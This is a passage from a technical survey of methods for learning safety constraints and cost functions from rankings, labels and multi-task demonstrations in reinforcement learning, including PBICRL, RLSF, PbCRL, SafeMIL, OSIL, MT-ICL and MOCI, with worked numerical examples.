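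Adding noise can't replace a safety ranking, because a worse policy isn't always more dangerous. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) found that a randomly initialised policy was highly unsafe in a simulator of motorway driving. Noise would probably produce a sensible ordering there. But if the constraint is a speed limit, a robot that twitches at random hardly moves, so it rarely breaks the limit. Ranking trajectories by noise would then assign the highest cost to standing still.

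Comparisons also determine only the differences between costs. Adding 10 to both costs in the first example gives 12 and 15, and the preference is still 95%. So even unlimited comparisons can't identify the budget. Assigning the safest behaviour a cost of zero fixes the zero point, but the budget could still be 1, 3 or 10. With costs of 2 and 5, these budgets would forbid both trips, one of them, or neither, respectively. A ranker who compares two terrible trips still has to put one of them first, so a trip ranked as safer may not be safe enough.

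### A known reward and unknown penalties

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, use overall rankings but assume that the reward is known. Their method, PBICRL, scores a state by

r(s) = Σⱼ (nⱼ + zⱼ pⱼ) fⱼ(s)

where fⱼ is a feature of the state, such as being inside a certain region, and nⱼ is its known reward weight. The unknown parts are the penalty pⱼ and a switch zⱼ, which is 1 if the feature is a constraint and 0 if it isn't. The score of a demonstration is its average over time steps, so long demonstrations don't score differently merely because they are long.

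The known reward provides a scale for the penalties. If a ranker prefers a trip with no violations and a reward of 90 to a trip with one violation and a reward of 100, the penalty for that violation is probably more than 10. If the same ranker prefers the trip with the violation to a trip with no violations and a reward of 80, the penalty is probably less than 20.

People sort the demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, instead of comparing every pair. The method then compares each demonstration with all those in worse groups. With 60 demonstrations in each of three groups, 180 sorting decisions yield 10,800 comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, though, and one demonstration in the wrong group produces many wrong comparisons.

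Sorting demonstrations into groups also gives little information about how bad the worst group is. Once the scores of two demonstrations differ by 5, the Bradley–Terry probability is already 99.3%, and a difference of 50 can barely raise it. PBICRL therefore subtracts a margin m from the better demonstration's score before calculating the probability. With a margin of 2, a 95% preference requires a score difference of 5 instead of 3. The user describes the relative gaps between the groups, for example by saying that bad and very bad are four times as far apart as good and bad. The method tries several sets of margins and keeps the set whose learned scores come closest to that ratio.

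For each set of margins, a random search finds the penalties:

1. Start with random penalties and switches.
2. Pick a feature at random and either flip its switch or change its penalty by a small random amount.
3. Calculate how probable the group rankings are under the new values.
4. Keep the new values if the rankings have become more probable. Otherwise keep them with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one.
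5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and return the most probable penalties and switches.

This is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that doesn't train a policy at any step. It occasionally accepts a worse value to keep the search from getting stuck, and the values it visits also show how uncertain the estimate is.

In the first full test, a point moved across a plane towards a goal, past one region with a true penalty of 10 and another with a true penalty of 100. PBICRL was given the reward for approaching the goal and the penalty of 1 per time step. With 60 demonstrations per group and no margins, it correctly identified the two constraint features but didn't separate the good, bad and very bad groups by the right amounts. An older Bayesian method without switches also gave penalties to features that should have had none. PBICRL's estimates improved significantly after the simulated user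 stated that the second gap between groups was about four times the first. This ratio came from the true rewards, so the test shows what happens when the user's description is right. A person who thinks of both violations simply as "bad" might give a very different ratio.

PBICRL can also estimate where a limit lies. Papadimitriou and Brown gave two simulated robots a hidden penalty for running past a set position, which was 8 for Half-Cheetah and 10 for the four-legged Ant. With 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, PBICRL estimated the position with a mean squared error of 0.073 for Half-Cheetah and 0.20 for Ant. Gaurav and colleagues' method, which learns from unranked demonstrations, had errors of 69.74 and 103.37. These correspond to typical distances of about 8.4 and 10.2 from the true limit, consistent with that method's tendency to put the limit close to where the robots started. It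 also took roughly six hours per run, six to seven times as long as PBICRL.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of ranking, because Gaurav and colleagues' method received 200 good demonstrations, some of which broke the constraint, and no examples marked as bad. PBICRL also needs enough data. With only 20 demonstrations per group, its error on Half-Cheetah averaged 50.68 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 98.68, so at least one run must have failed badly. All the demonstrations came from trained policies rather than people.

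PBICRL learns penalties, so it doesn't need a budget. But as in the lion example, a large enough reward in a new task can outweigh a penalty. An engineer who wants a hard constraint could instead forbid every feature whose switch is on, which keeps the learned rule but ignores how severe each violation is.

### Labels that place the threshold

The method needs some absolute judgements to learn a limit. Chirra and colleagues use only absolute judgements in their method, RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback). An evaluator watches a trajectory that the learner has produced and marks each segment as safe or unsafe. A segment is unsafe if it contains any unsafe step. RLSF learns which steps are unsafe but assumes the budget is known.

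The difficulty is working out which step in an unsafe segment was to blame. The exact likelihood multiplies the safety probabilities of all the steps in a segment, and for long segments this product collapses towards zero. RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier. Given enough data, the estimated probability that a step is safe is

p_safe(s, a) = d_safe(s, a) / [d_safe(s, a) + d_unsafe(s, a)]

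where d_safe and d_unsafe are how often the step appears in safe and unsafe segments. A step has a cost of 1 if p_safe is below one half and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the evaluator labels whole trips, and 60% of them contain a violation. An ordinary stretch of road that appears in every trip then gets the label "unsafe" 60% of the time, so the method assigns it a cost too. Unsafe steps always get the right label, so the learned cost can be too high but never too low. Chirra and colleagues prove that if the labels are correct and there is enough feedback to cover every state, a policy within the budget under the learned cost is also within it under the true cost.

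Shorter segments reduce the overestimate but mean more work for the evaluator. RLSF used labels for every step in the driving simulator and in two tasks with small obstacles, Goal and Push. In the other tasks, one label covered a whole episode. The evaluator was a script with access to the true cost. To reduce the number of labels needed, the evaluator labeled only trajectories that contained enough unfamiliar states. In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF reached at least about 80% of the return of the best run with known costs, usually with few violations.

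The PbCRL method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) learns a cost function from both safety labels and comparisons. The budget is 0, so very safe trips can have negative costs. The training loss has three terms.

The pairwise term is the Bradley–Terry loss for comparisons on safety.

The safety term treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary trip exactly at the safety threshold. A trip with cost C is safe with probability 1 / (1 + exp(C)). The labels locate the threshold, which comparisons between trips leave undetermined. If a trip with a cost of 2 is labeled safe and one with a cost of 5 is labeled unsafe, the method has to subtract a number between 2 and 5 from both costs. Subtracting 3, for example, gives −1 and 2. Labels for trips with costs between 2 and 5 would narrow the range.

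Even perfect labels and comparisons don't determine the average cost, which is what the budget limits. Suppose that eight of ten trips have a cost of −1 each and the other two have a cost of 10 each because one collision led to others. The average is 1.2, which is over the limit. A model that gives the two bad trips a cost of 3 each still ranks and labels every trip correctly, but its average is −0.2, so the policy appears to be within the limit. Li and colleagues argue that standard Bradley–Terry models tend to underestimate the average in this way because they learn fairly symmetric cost distributions, while true safety costs have a long upper tail.

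The safety term includes a dead zone δ to counter this. For an unsafe trip, the method replaces C with C − δ, so the cost has to rise well above the limit before the loss becomes small. With δ = 1 and a current cost of 2, the upward pressure on the cost is 0.27 instead of 0.12. Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives unsafe trips higher costs than the same loss without it. The higher costs make the upper tail heavier, but the proof doesn't establish that the tail is the right size.

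A third term rewards the model for spreading out its predicted costs, to give the policy a clearer signal during training. The term is proportional to the variance of those costs divided by the entropy of the preference labels. Weighting it too heavily made training unstable, and the return on Goal fell from 23.4 to 6.5.

The method first learns from 18,000 queries collected in advance, then from another 2,000 about its own policy's trips. In this second stage, it also adjusts δ so that the share of trips it predicts to be unsafe matches the share labelled unsafe. The extra queries seem worthwhile, because on Goal, where the budget is 20, the policy's cost was 22.7 without them and 18.5 with them.

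The table gives return and true cost on five of the six robot tasks, averaged over five runs. The budget is in brackets after each task.

| Task | True cost known | PbCRL | Plain Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Button (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |
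| Half-Cheetah (5) | 2,619 / 4.8 | 2,367 / 4.7 | 2,494 / 5.6 | 2,084 / 3.3 |
| Walker2d (5) | 3,057 / 4.9 | 2,659 / 4.6 | 2,807 / 4.9 | 2,415 / 3.7 |

PbCRL stayed within the budget on every task, while the plain model exceeded it on every task except Walker2d, where it also earned more reward than PbCRL. On Button, the plain model predicted the labels slightly better (82% versus 80%) but exceeded the budget by more than a quarter. Prediction accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a method has learned the right limit.

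RLSF looks much worse here than in Chirra and colleagues' own tests, where its reward was 24.7 on a version of Goal with a budget of 40. They labelled every step of that task, whereas Li and colleagues gave RLSF feedback on whole trajectories, the setting in which it overestimates costs most. The table fairly compares methods that receive coarse feedback, but it doesn't show that RLSF fails when an evaluator can label single steps.

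The results also depend heavily on the dead zone. On Goal, the policy's true cost was 28.1 with an initial δ of 0, 27.5 with 0.1, 18.5 with 1 and 16.5 with 2. The labels are supposed to set the threshold, but the choice of δ decided whether the policy stayed within the budget of 20. Li and colleagues could tell that 1 was a good choice because they knew the true costs. Someone who didn't know them would have to rely on the automatic adjustment or on new labels for the finished policy's trajectories.

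The labels in the robot and driving tasks came from the true cost function. In one small experiment, Li and colleagues used data labelled by people to train a language model with a billion parameters to be helpful and harmless. Another language model judged its answers less harmful than the original model's in 82.1% of cases, compared with 76.5% for an earlier method with a plain Bradley–Terry cost. The annotators labelled text, though, so the result is only weak evidence of how well people would label trips.

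If people supplied the labels, what they meant by "unsafe" would also matter. In the simulated tasks, a trip is unsafe if its cost is above the budget, so the labels and the limit on average cost use the same budget. A passenger who calls every trip with a near miss unsafe is applying a rule to each trip, and a limit on the average doesn't enforce that rule.

### A few bad trips and a large pool

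Often the only labelled trips are bad ones. Crashes lead to reports and red-light cameras record offences, but nobody certifies the other trips as safe. This gives a two-level ranking, with a small set of bad trips below a large unlabelled pool that is better on average but contains some bad trips.

The studies here select high-return trips for both sets. This helps separate return from cost, because a bad trip with as high a return as the others was probably labeled bad for a reason other than its return. Features that the bad trips happen to share can still mislead. For example, if the cameras work only at night, driving in the dark may look costly.

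SafeDICE, a 2023 method, subtracts the bad behaviour from the pool. If a share b of the pool is bad and the bad examples are typical, the occupancy measure of the good part is

ρ_good = (ρ_pool − b ρ_bad) / (1 − b)

The method estimates the ratio of ρ_good to ρ_pool with a classifier that distinguishes bad trips from the pool, and uses this ratio to learn weights for imitation. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) identifies the weakness as the assumption that every trip in the pool has either a low cost or a high one. Suppose that a third of the pool has a cost of 0, a third 5 and a third 10, and that the bad examples all have a cost of 10. Subtracting the worst third leaves the other two thirds, with an average cost of 2.5. The method then imitates the trips with a cost of 5 as if they were good.

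A simpler approach uses the Bradley–Terry model to rank every trip in the pool above every bad trip. If only 10% of the pool is good, 90% of these comparisons are between two bad trips and carry no information about how good and bad trips differ. SafeMIL instead compares bags of K trips. A bag from the pool contains at least one good trip with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ, where α is the share of good trips in the pool. With α = 10%, this probability is 10% for a single trip, 81% for 16 trips and 99.9% for 64. SafeMIL learns a cost whose average is higher over a bag of bad trips than over a bag from the pool.

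Burnwal and colleagues state in the SafeMIL paper that the comparison is correct with this probability if all bad trips have similar costs. If they don't, it can be wrong much more often. Suppose that good trips cost 0 and bad trips cost 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The average cost is 10 for the bad set and 9 for the pool, and with 64 trips per bag, the bag from the bad set has the higher cost only about 86% of the time. Larger bags still help because averaging over more trips reduces the noise.

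SafeMIL then imitates the pool, giving each trip a weight of exp(−cost / β), which is a confidence weight based on rule-keeping instead of skill. Burnwal and colleagues used 50 bad and 200 unlabelled trips per task. In three tasks with speed limits, SafeMIL had lower costs than every method they compared it with. In three navigation tasks, it did better than the other methods on one and about as well on the other two, although a version of T-REX kept to the constraint better in a task called Circle. They varied the bag size on one task, and larger bags lowered the cost until it levelled off.

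The pool in these tests contained only trajectories from the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of a larger dataset, which favours any method that expects two cost levels. The same team used pools with a range of costs for its next method, OSIL.

OSIL returns to comparing single segments of trips but adds a second term to the loss, which encourages the model to represent steps from the same segment similarly. Evidence about one step can then inform the estimated costs of neighbouring steps. In the OSIL experiments, removing this term raised costs without increasing return. Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the comparisons are wrong because the pool contains high-cost trips, but they found that this did little harm on average.

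OSIL also uses the cost differently. It imitates the whole pool while penalizing the policy for its expected future cost, rather than giving less weight to high-cost trips. A policy can therefore copy most of a trip and avoid its dangerous part. Across the six tasks, Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL was nearly 2.8 times better than the best alternative. SafeDICE performed about as badly as plain imitation on most of these tasks, which fits their criticism of its two-level assumption. In Circle, OSIL did worse as they reduced the bad examples from 50 to 5, though it stayed ahead of the other methods.

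None of this identifies the budget. SafeMIL requires the user to choose β or a cut-off, and OSIL replaces the budget with an adjustable penalty on cost. Both can make a policy safer than the pool, but neither shows whether it is safe enough. The experiments check this by comparing the learned policy with one trained on the true costs, which isn't possible when those costs are unknown.

### Rankers with different standards

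All these methods learn one cost function, so they assume that everyone who ranks or labels trips applies the same standard. This assumption can fail in two ways even when people want the same things from a journey.

People may agree on what is worse but not on what is acceptable. Two passengers might both prefer a trip with less close following, while one accepts 30 seconds of it and the other accepts none. Their comparisons agree because they don't depend on either passenger's budget, so pooling them does no harm. But one passenger would label a trip with 15 seconds of close following acceptable, and the other would label it unacceptable.

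Suppose that 60% of labellers call this trip safe and 40% call it unsafe. RLSF, with a label for each step, estimates p_safe as 0.6 and sets the cost to 0 for everyone. If the shares were reversed, the cost would be 1. The safety term in PbCRL also depends on the share of safe labels. Ignoring the other terms of the loss, a trip counts as safe without a dead zone if more than half of its labels are "safe". With δ = 1, the required share rises to about 59%, and even a very large δ can't raise it above two thirds. Both methods therefore lose the stricter passengers' rule if those passengers are a small enough minority, just as the private-car drivers' rule was lost when the dataset contained enough taxis.

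People may also disagree about what counts as a cost. Suppose 60% of rankers care only about distances below 20 metres and 40% care about distances below 40. They compare a trip that never gets closer than 40 metres with one that spends 30 seconds at 25 metres. The 20-metre rankers see no difference and answer at random. The others choose the first trip 95% of the time, which corresponds to a cost difference of 3. Together they choose it 68% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.76 under the Bradley–Terry model. That matches neither group's view and is below their weighted average of 1.2. The result also depends on the number of comparisons from each group, as in Kim and colleagues' example with the mediocre demonstrators.

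Random labelling errors and disagreements between people with different standards can produce similar overall error rates but have different effects. Li and colleagues flipped some of the preference labels at random and measured how far the learned distribution of costs was from the true one. On Goal, the distance for PbCRL rose from 16.8 with clean labels to 24.5 with 5% noise, 36.8 with 10% and 82.8 with 30%. The plain model's distance rose from 42.7 with clean labels to 79.6 with 30% noise, so PbCRL was more accurate at moderate noise but lost its advantage at 30%. Random flips affect all kinds of trips, whereas people with different standards disagree mainly about trips near the limit. If a quarter of trips are in the disputed range and 40% of the labels there go against the majority, only 10% of all labels look wrong, but they all concern trips used to work out where the limit is.

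Asking the same question more than once can distinguish the two. In the example, a 40-metre ranker who sees the same pair again gives the same answer about 90% of the time, and two 40-metre rankers agree equally often. A 40-metre ranker and a 20-metre ranker agree only half the time. If people are more consistent with themselves than with each other, their standards probably differ, although some may remember their earlier answer.

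If the dataset records who gave each label, one possible remedy is to learn a single cost function from everybody's comparisons and a separate threshold bₖ for each ranker k:

P(ranker k calls τ safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(C(τ) − bₖ))

This suits the two passengers, who agree on the order of trips but not on the limit. The 20-metre and 40-metre rankers would still need different cost functions. None of the methods in this section includes such thresholds, so their benefit is untested here. Even with these thresholds, someone would have to decide whose a new policy should obey.

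## One constraint shared by demonstrators with different goals

Differences in goals are easier to handle than differences in rules, and they can even help. When everyone obeys the same rule, people with different goals go to different places, and each visit shows that the place is allowed.

Suppose a floor has 100 tiles, of which 10 are forbidden, and everyone heading for a certain door uses the same 20 tiles. A method that forbids every unvisited tile would forbid 80, 70 of them by mistake. If people heading for each additional goal use 20 permitted tiles chosen at random, independently of the other goals, the number of mistakes falls to about 54 with two goals, 26 with five and 7 with ten. It would fall more slowly in a real building, because people with different goals share entrances and corridors.

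New goals also provide evidence for the real prohibitions. When someone walks around a patch of floor that their shortest route crosses, that is much better evidence that the patch is forbidden than when someone with no reason to go there avoids it. The most useful goals are therefore those whose best routes would pass through many different places if nothing were forbidden.

### A game with one constraint and many policies

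*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* turns this idea into an algorithm called multi-task inverse constraint learning (MT-ICL). The algorithm requires a known reward for each task and assumes that all tasks share the same dynamics and constraint. It extends the game from the section on pooled data, in which one player chooses a cost function and the other chooses a policy. In MT-ICL, the second player chooses a separate policy for each task, while the first still chooses a single cost function, with values between −1 and 1.

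1. Discard any candidate cost function that gives the demonstrators of some task an expected cost above zero.
2. For each task, train a policy to maximise that task's reward while its expected cost under the current cost function stays at or below zero.
3. Add up how much more the trained policies cost than the demonstrators, over all tasks and all rounds so far. Choose the cost function that makes this total largest, with a penalty that keeps the choice stable from round to round.
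4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the cost function that does best on held-out data.

In step 2, each task has its own penalty weight on the cost. The lion example showed that a single weight for all tasks would not be enough. With separate weights, the cost function only has to mark where the lion is, and training raises the weight until the policy stays away.

In practice, the team trained a neural network by regression, with a label of 1 for states that the trained policies visited and −1 for states that the demonstrators visited. The network's output is between 0 and 1. If the policies visit a state L times and the demonstrators visit it E times, the best-fitting output is

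(L − E) / (L + E), or 0 if this is negative

With only one task, a permitted cell in the corner of a maze can look like a wall. A policy that still explores a little might visit the cell 0.05 times per trip, while the demonstrators never do, so the output is 1. If a second task's route passes through the cell, and the policy and the demonstrators each visit it 0.8 times per trip on that task, the totals become 0.85 and 0.8, and the output falls to 0.03. A real wall that the policies hit 0.5 times and the demonstrators never touch keeps an output of 1. If the demonstrators hit it 0.01 times, the output would still be 0.96, so this version tolerates an occasional lapse better than a strict forbidden set does.

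The main test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one incurred a cost of 1. Each of the ten tasks had its own goal in the right-hand column. After one round, the policies matched the demonstrators' reward and violations across all ten tasks. After more rounds, the cost function approximately reproduced the whole maze. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks.

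The team also trained ten separate networks, one for each task, and combined their outputs by taking either the average or the highest, but neither method worked. If the robot uses a free cell in only two of the ten tasks and the other eight networks output 1 (forbidden) for it, the average is 0.8 and the highest output is 1. Taking the lowest output would correctly mark the cell as free, but it would also mark as free any wall that the robot had no reason to approach in at least one task. A single network trained on all the data avoids this problem because each task has the most influence where its own trips go.

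The robot in the maze test already had a route planner that worked on a 10-by-10 grid and controllers for walking in four directions. This made the test easier, since the task was mainly to find the walls.

### How many goals are enough

According to the theory behind MT-ICL, identifying the cost function exactly requires as many different expert policies as there are state–action pairs, or 400 on a 10-by-10 grid with four moves. Each expert must be optimal and have something to gain from breaking the rule, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. The team considers this too demanding, since a learner only needs to know the constraint in states that its rewards might lead it to visit.

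A weaker guarantee also holds for tasks drawn at random from some distribution. With enough tasks, the learned constraint leads to policies that are almost as safe and as rewarding as the demonstrators', on average over new tasks from the same distribution. The number of tasks required grows slowly with the number of candidate constraints but quickly as the permitted error shrinks. For 1,000 candidates, an error of a tenth of the trip's length and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof gives about 2,100 tasks. Such formulas usually overestimate the number needed. Ten tasks were enough in the maze, though the guarantee doesn't cover that result. Because the guarantee applies only to the average, a policy for an unusual task could still be unsafe.

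The tasks need to share their dynamics because the states that the method learns to forbid depend on those dynamics. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, which uses a version of MT-ICL to train safety filters, cites a proof by Qadri and colleagues that an ideal learner with demonstrations of several tasks infers a set containing the failures themselves and every state from which failure has become unavoidable. A car doing 100 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 48 metres, while a loaded lorry at the same speed that brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 77. At 60 metres from a wall, the car can still stop and the lorry can't. A constraint learned from cars would therefore allow states in which a lorry is certain to crash, although both drivers obey the same rule against hitting walls.

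The rewards also have to be correct. The same paper warns that if experts depart from the assumed behaviour for reasons other than safety, the states they skip become part of the learned constraint. For example, if the dataset lists the wrong destination for a commuter, the learned constraint could forbid places that are safe.

### Mixing only what people have demonstrated

In 2023, Lindner and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need the rewards. According to *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, it treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and restricts the learner to mixtures of the demonstrated behaviour. If several policies each stay within a shared budget, any mixture of them does too, so every policy in this set is safe if every demonstrator was. The set is the convex hull of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, or all their weighted averages. A new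 demonstrator can enlarge the set but never shrink it, and a wrongly recorded goal has no effect because the method doesn't use goals.

The drawback is that the learner can't do anything new. A mixture's expected reward is also an average over the policies in it, so for any new reward the best mixture is no better than the best single demonstrated policy. Suppose people have shown how to drive safely to the station and to the school, and the new destination is a library halfway between them. The method can only offer whichever of the two trips scores better, whereas MT-ICL could use streets from both. The MT-ICL paper also argues that a learner that replays earlier behaviour may do very badly on a new task.

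One rule-breaker among the demonstrators can undo the safety guarantee. Suppose the budget is 3 and three demonstrators have expected costs of 0, 2 and 10. A mixture of the last two stays within the budget only if the rule-breaker's share is at most one eighth. But the learner chooses the shares to maximize its new reward, so if breaking the rule earns the most reward, it gives the rule-breaker a share of 100% and has an expected cost of 10.

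Adding careful demonstrators doesn't remove the rule-breaker's policy from the convex set. It does help a budget fitted to everyone's average, which the rule-breaker would raise by only about 0.01 if there were a thousand careful demonstrators. The convex method has no rewards to compare behaviour with, so it can't detect that the rule-breaker gained by taking a forbidden route. Someone has to check each demonstrator before adding them to the set.

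### MOCI: when nobody recorded the goals

Often the goals are unknown but still matter, because a learner needs them to tell a detour from a preference. Shah and colleagues infer the goals and the shared constraint together with a method called MOCI (multi-objective constraint inference). It assumes a known number of demonstrator types, who differ in what they like but avoid the same forbidden states. The probability of a trip τ is then

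P(τ) = Σ_k w_k · exp(θ_k · f(τ)) · I(τ, C) / Z(C, θ_k)

Here w_k is the mixture share of type k, f(τ) counts the tiles of each terrain that the trip crosses, and θ_k is how much type k likes each terrain. I(τ, C) and Z mean the same as in Scobee and Sastry's formula. The types have separate preferences but share one forbidden set C.

MOCI starts with random preferences, equal shares and nothing forbidden. It then repeats the following steps until the likelihood stops improving.

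1. **Assignment.** For each trip i, calculate the probability that it came from type k:

   q_ik = w_k P_k(τᵢ) / Σ_j w_j P_j(τᵢ)

2. **Shares and preferences.** Set w_k to the average of q_ik over all trips. Then adjust θ_k in the direction

   Σᵢ q_ik [f(τᵢ) − average of f under the current model of type k]

3. **Constraint.** List all states that no trip visited. Find the one that would raise the total log-likelihood most if it were forbidden, and add it to C. Continue until the best remaining candidate brings less than a threshold d.

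This is an expectation–maximisation algorithm, a standard way to fit mixtures when nobody knows which group each observation belongs to. For example, suppose one type scores grass at +1 and rocks at −1, the other type reverses these scores, and the two are otherwise symmetrical. A trip over three grass tiles and one rock tile earns 2 for a grass-lover and −2 for a rock-lover. If the two types have equal shares, the assignment step gives a probability of e² / (e² + e⁻²), or 98%, that the trip was a grass-lover's.

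The constraint step can be written more simply when the assignments are this clear. Let p_k(c) be the probability that a type-k walker under the current model would cross tile c. Forbidding c removes that fraction of the model's trips and makes the remaining ones more likely, so the average log-likelihood per trip rises by

Σ_k w_k · [−log(1 − p_k(c))]

This is never negative, because nobody visited c. Without the threshold, MOCI would eventually forbid every unvisited tile. Shah and colleagues measure the gain per trip so that one threshold can work for datasets of different sizes, and they tried thresholds of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 2. If both types are equally likely to cross a tile, MOCI forbids it at these thresholds when an unconstrained walker would cross it on at least 1%, 5%, 39% and 86% of trips, respectively. In their tests, the threshold of 2 had the lowest rate of false prohibitions.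 The formula predicts this, but such a high threshold would also miss most real obstacles, and the rate of false prohibitions doesn't count those misses.

Two tastes were not enough to prevent the false prohibitions on unvisited tiles described earlier. Both types walked from the top left corner to the bottom right, so their tastes changed only the route. Trips to the ten destinations in the maze probably ruled out more false prohibitions than two tastes could. The rate of false prohibitions rose slightly on larger grids, where the same 20 trips covered less of the floor. The rate fell as the number of trips grew and then levelled off, perhaps because more walks by the same two types don't reach new areas.

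Learning preferences and constraints together also makes it ambiguous whether people avoid a tile because they dislike it or because it is forbidden. The obstacles in this grid are water tiles, and water is also a terrain that a walker can like or dislike. Since nobody steps on water, the preference update lowers its score for as long as the model expects anyone to cross it. Once the score is low enough, p_k(c) is close to zero and forbidding the tile gains almost nothing. The result can therefore depend on how far the preferences have adapted before the constraint step. Shah and colleagues identified the water tiles as constraints and also learned negative scores for water, so their fitted model contained both explanations. If a new reward made crossing the water very attractive, only the prohibition would still keep walkers off it.

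As with other hard-constraint methods, if one demonstrator crosses a forbidden tile, the method treats that tile as allowed for everyone. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not handle soft constraints. They also warn that using the wrong number of demonstrator types can distort the inferred preferences or split one group into two.

### One preference type or two

On a 5-by-5 grid, Shah and colleagues report a constraint error (the mean squared difference between the true and inferred constraints) of 0.027 for MOCI. Two methods that assume a single type of demonstrator had larger errors, 0.25 for the method of McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for the permissibility-function method of *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar and colleagues, 2021 version). If each tile is either right or wrong, these errors correspond to about 0.7, 6 and 9 wrong tiles out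 of 25. The comparison doesn't show how much the errors varied between runs.

Shah and colleagues' ablation suggests that this difference does not come from using two preference types. They ran MOCI on the same mixed data with one preference type and with two, using 50 random datasets. The table gives averages, with standard deviations for the constraint error. Precision is the share of tiles marked as forbidden that were obstacles, and recall is the share of obstacles that the method found.

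| | One preference type | Two preference types |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint error | 0.0267 ± 0.0376 | 0.0233 ± 0.0324 |
| Precision | 0.857 | 0.869 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.955 |
| Rate of false prohibitions | 0.0219 | 0.0206 |
| Average log-likelihood per trip | −203.732 | −203.699 |

With one type, MOCI already has an error of 0.0267, almost the same as the 0.027 in the comparison with other methods. Adding a second type lowers the error by 0.0034. If the two sets of runs were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.007, so chance could easily explain it. Both versions used the same datasets, so a paired test might be more sensitive, but Shah and colleagues claim statistical significance only for the likelihood. The reported rates are consistent with a grid of 36 tiles with 4 obstacles. On such a grid, the second type reduces the number of wrong tiles per run from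 0.96 to 0.84.

The likelihood hardly improves either. A gain of 0.033 makes each trip about 3% more probable, so on this grid one set of preferences describes the mixed data nearly as well as two.

This makes sense because the constraint step's list of candidates contains every tile that nobody in the pool visited, however many types the model has. Most of the benefit of varied goals therefore comes from pooling the trips. The number of types affects only the estimates of how often people would have crossed a tile, which matter near the threshold. Suppose each of two types would cross an unattractive free tile on 2% of trips, but a model with a single averaged taste predicts 10%. Forbidding the tile gains 0.02 with two types and 0.11 with one, so with a threshold of 0.05, the single-type model wrongly forbids it.

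Such cases seem to have been rare here, though they might be common with more extreme tastes. The ablation also doesn't explain the large advantage over the older methods. The reason may be that those methods need a reward in advance, and no single reward is right for a mixed group, whereas even one-type MOCI fits its preferences to the data. Collecting trips with more varied destinations is probably a better use of effort than modelling the types for someone who only wants the shared constraint, but finding out what each person likes still requires the mixture.

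### Crowd preferences and the Borda count

People's preferences can reflect a shared safety rule, just as their demonstrations can. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) considers a crowd of people who compare trips, each according to their own goal and a common dislike of unsafe actions. Nobody records the goals or labels safety separately. The simplest approach fits one Bradley–Terry score to everybody's comparisons, which raises the question of what that score means.

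Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell answered this in 2024 with a theorem that Lin and Brown build on. With unlimited data, the fitted score ranks the options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. For a set of n options, the Borda count of option a is

B(a) = (1/n) Σ_b P(a randomly chosen person prefers a to b)

with ties counting as one half. In other words, an option scores highly if it wins a large share of its comparisons, over all opponents and all people. The average gives every opponent equal weight, so it describes a dataset that compares all pairs equally often.

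The fitted score can differ from what most people want. Suppose 60% of people rank three trips A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Trip A beats both others for 60% of people, so it averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 wins. Trip B averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 wins, and C averages 0.4. The fitted score puts B first, although 60% of people prefer A to B.

Unanimous preferences survive, however. If everyone prefers a to b, then a beats every option that b beats, for every person, so a has the higher Borda count whatever the mixture shares are. Lin and Brown use this to show when a pooled score protects safety. Let M be the penalty that each person attaches to an unsafe step, T the number of steps in a trip and g the largest size of the goal reward in a single step. Goals alone can separate two trips by at most 2Tg. If

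M > 2Tg

then one unsafe step outweighs any difference in goals. Everyone prefers every safe trip to every unsafe one, and so does the pooled score.

The condition is hard to meet. In one of Lin and Brown's tests, which compares 64-step segments with a goal reward of at most 1 per step, M would have to exceed 128. They set M to 10 because larger penalties made it harder to train the simulated agents that supplied the data. A segment with a single unsafe step could therefore win a comparison if it earned at least 11 more from the goal. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two tests where they examined the pooled score, it was still higher for safe trips than for unsafe ones, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that result.

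### When one group's goal takes over

The order of two safe trips is a different matter, because people with different goals disagree about it. Lin and Brown prove that the pooled score reproduces one group's entire ranking if the group's share of the comparisons is above

(n − 1) / (m + n)

where n is the number of trips. To find m, take every pair of trips on which people disagree, count the trips that this group ranks between the two, and use the smallest count. In the three-trip example, the 60% group ranks nothing between A and B, so m = 0 and the threshold is 2/3. At 60%, the group doesn't get its way. At 70%, A would have 1.4 wins and B 1.3, so the score would follow the group's ranking exactly.

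The threshold is always at least one half. With 100 trips and m = 0 it is 99%, so for large datasets the theorem often applies only to an overwhelming majority. A share that meets the threshold is certain to be enough, but a smaller one may be too. When two groups rank all safe trips in opposite orders, a tighter version of the bound shows that any share above half is enough.

This becomes a problem when somebody uses the pooled score to make a new task safe. The obvious way is to train a policy on a weighted sum,

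(1 − ω) × new reward + ω × pooled score

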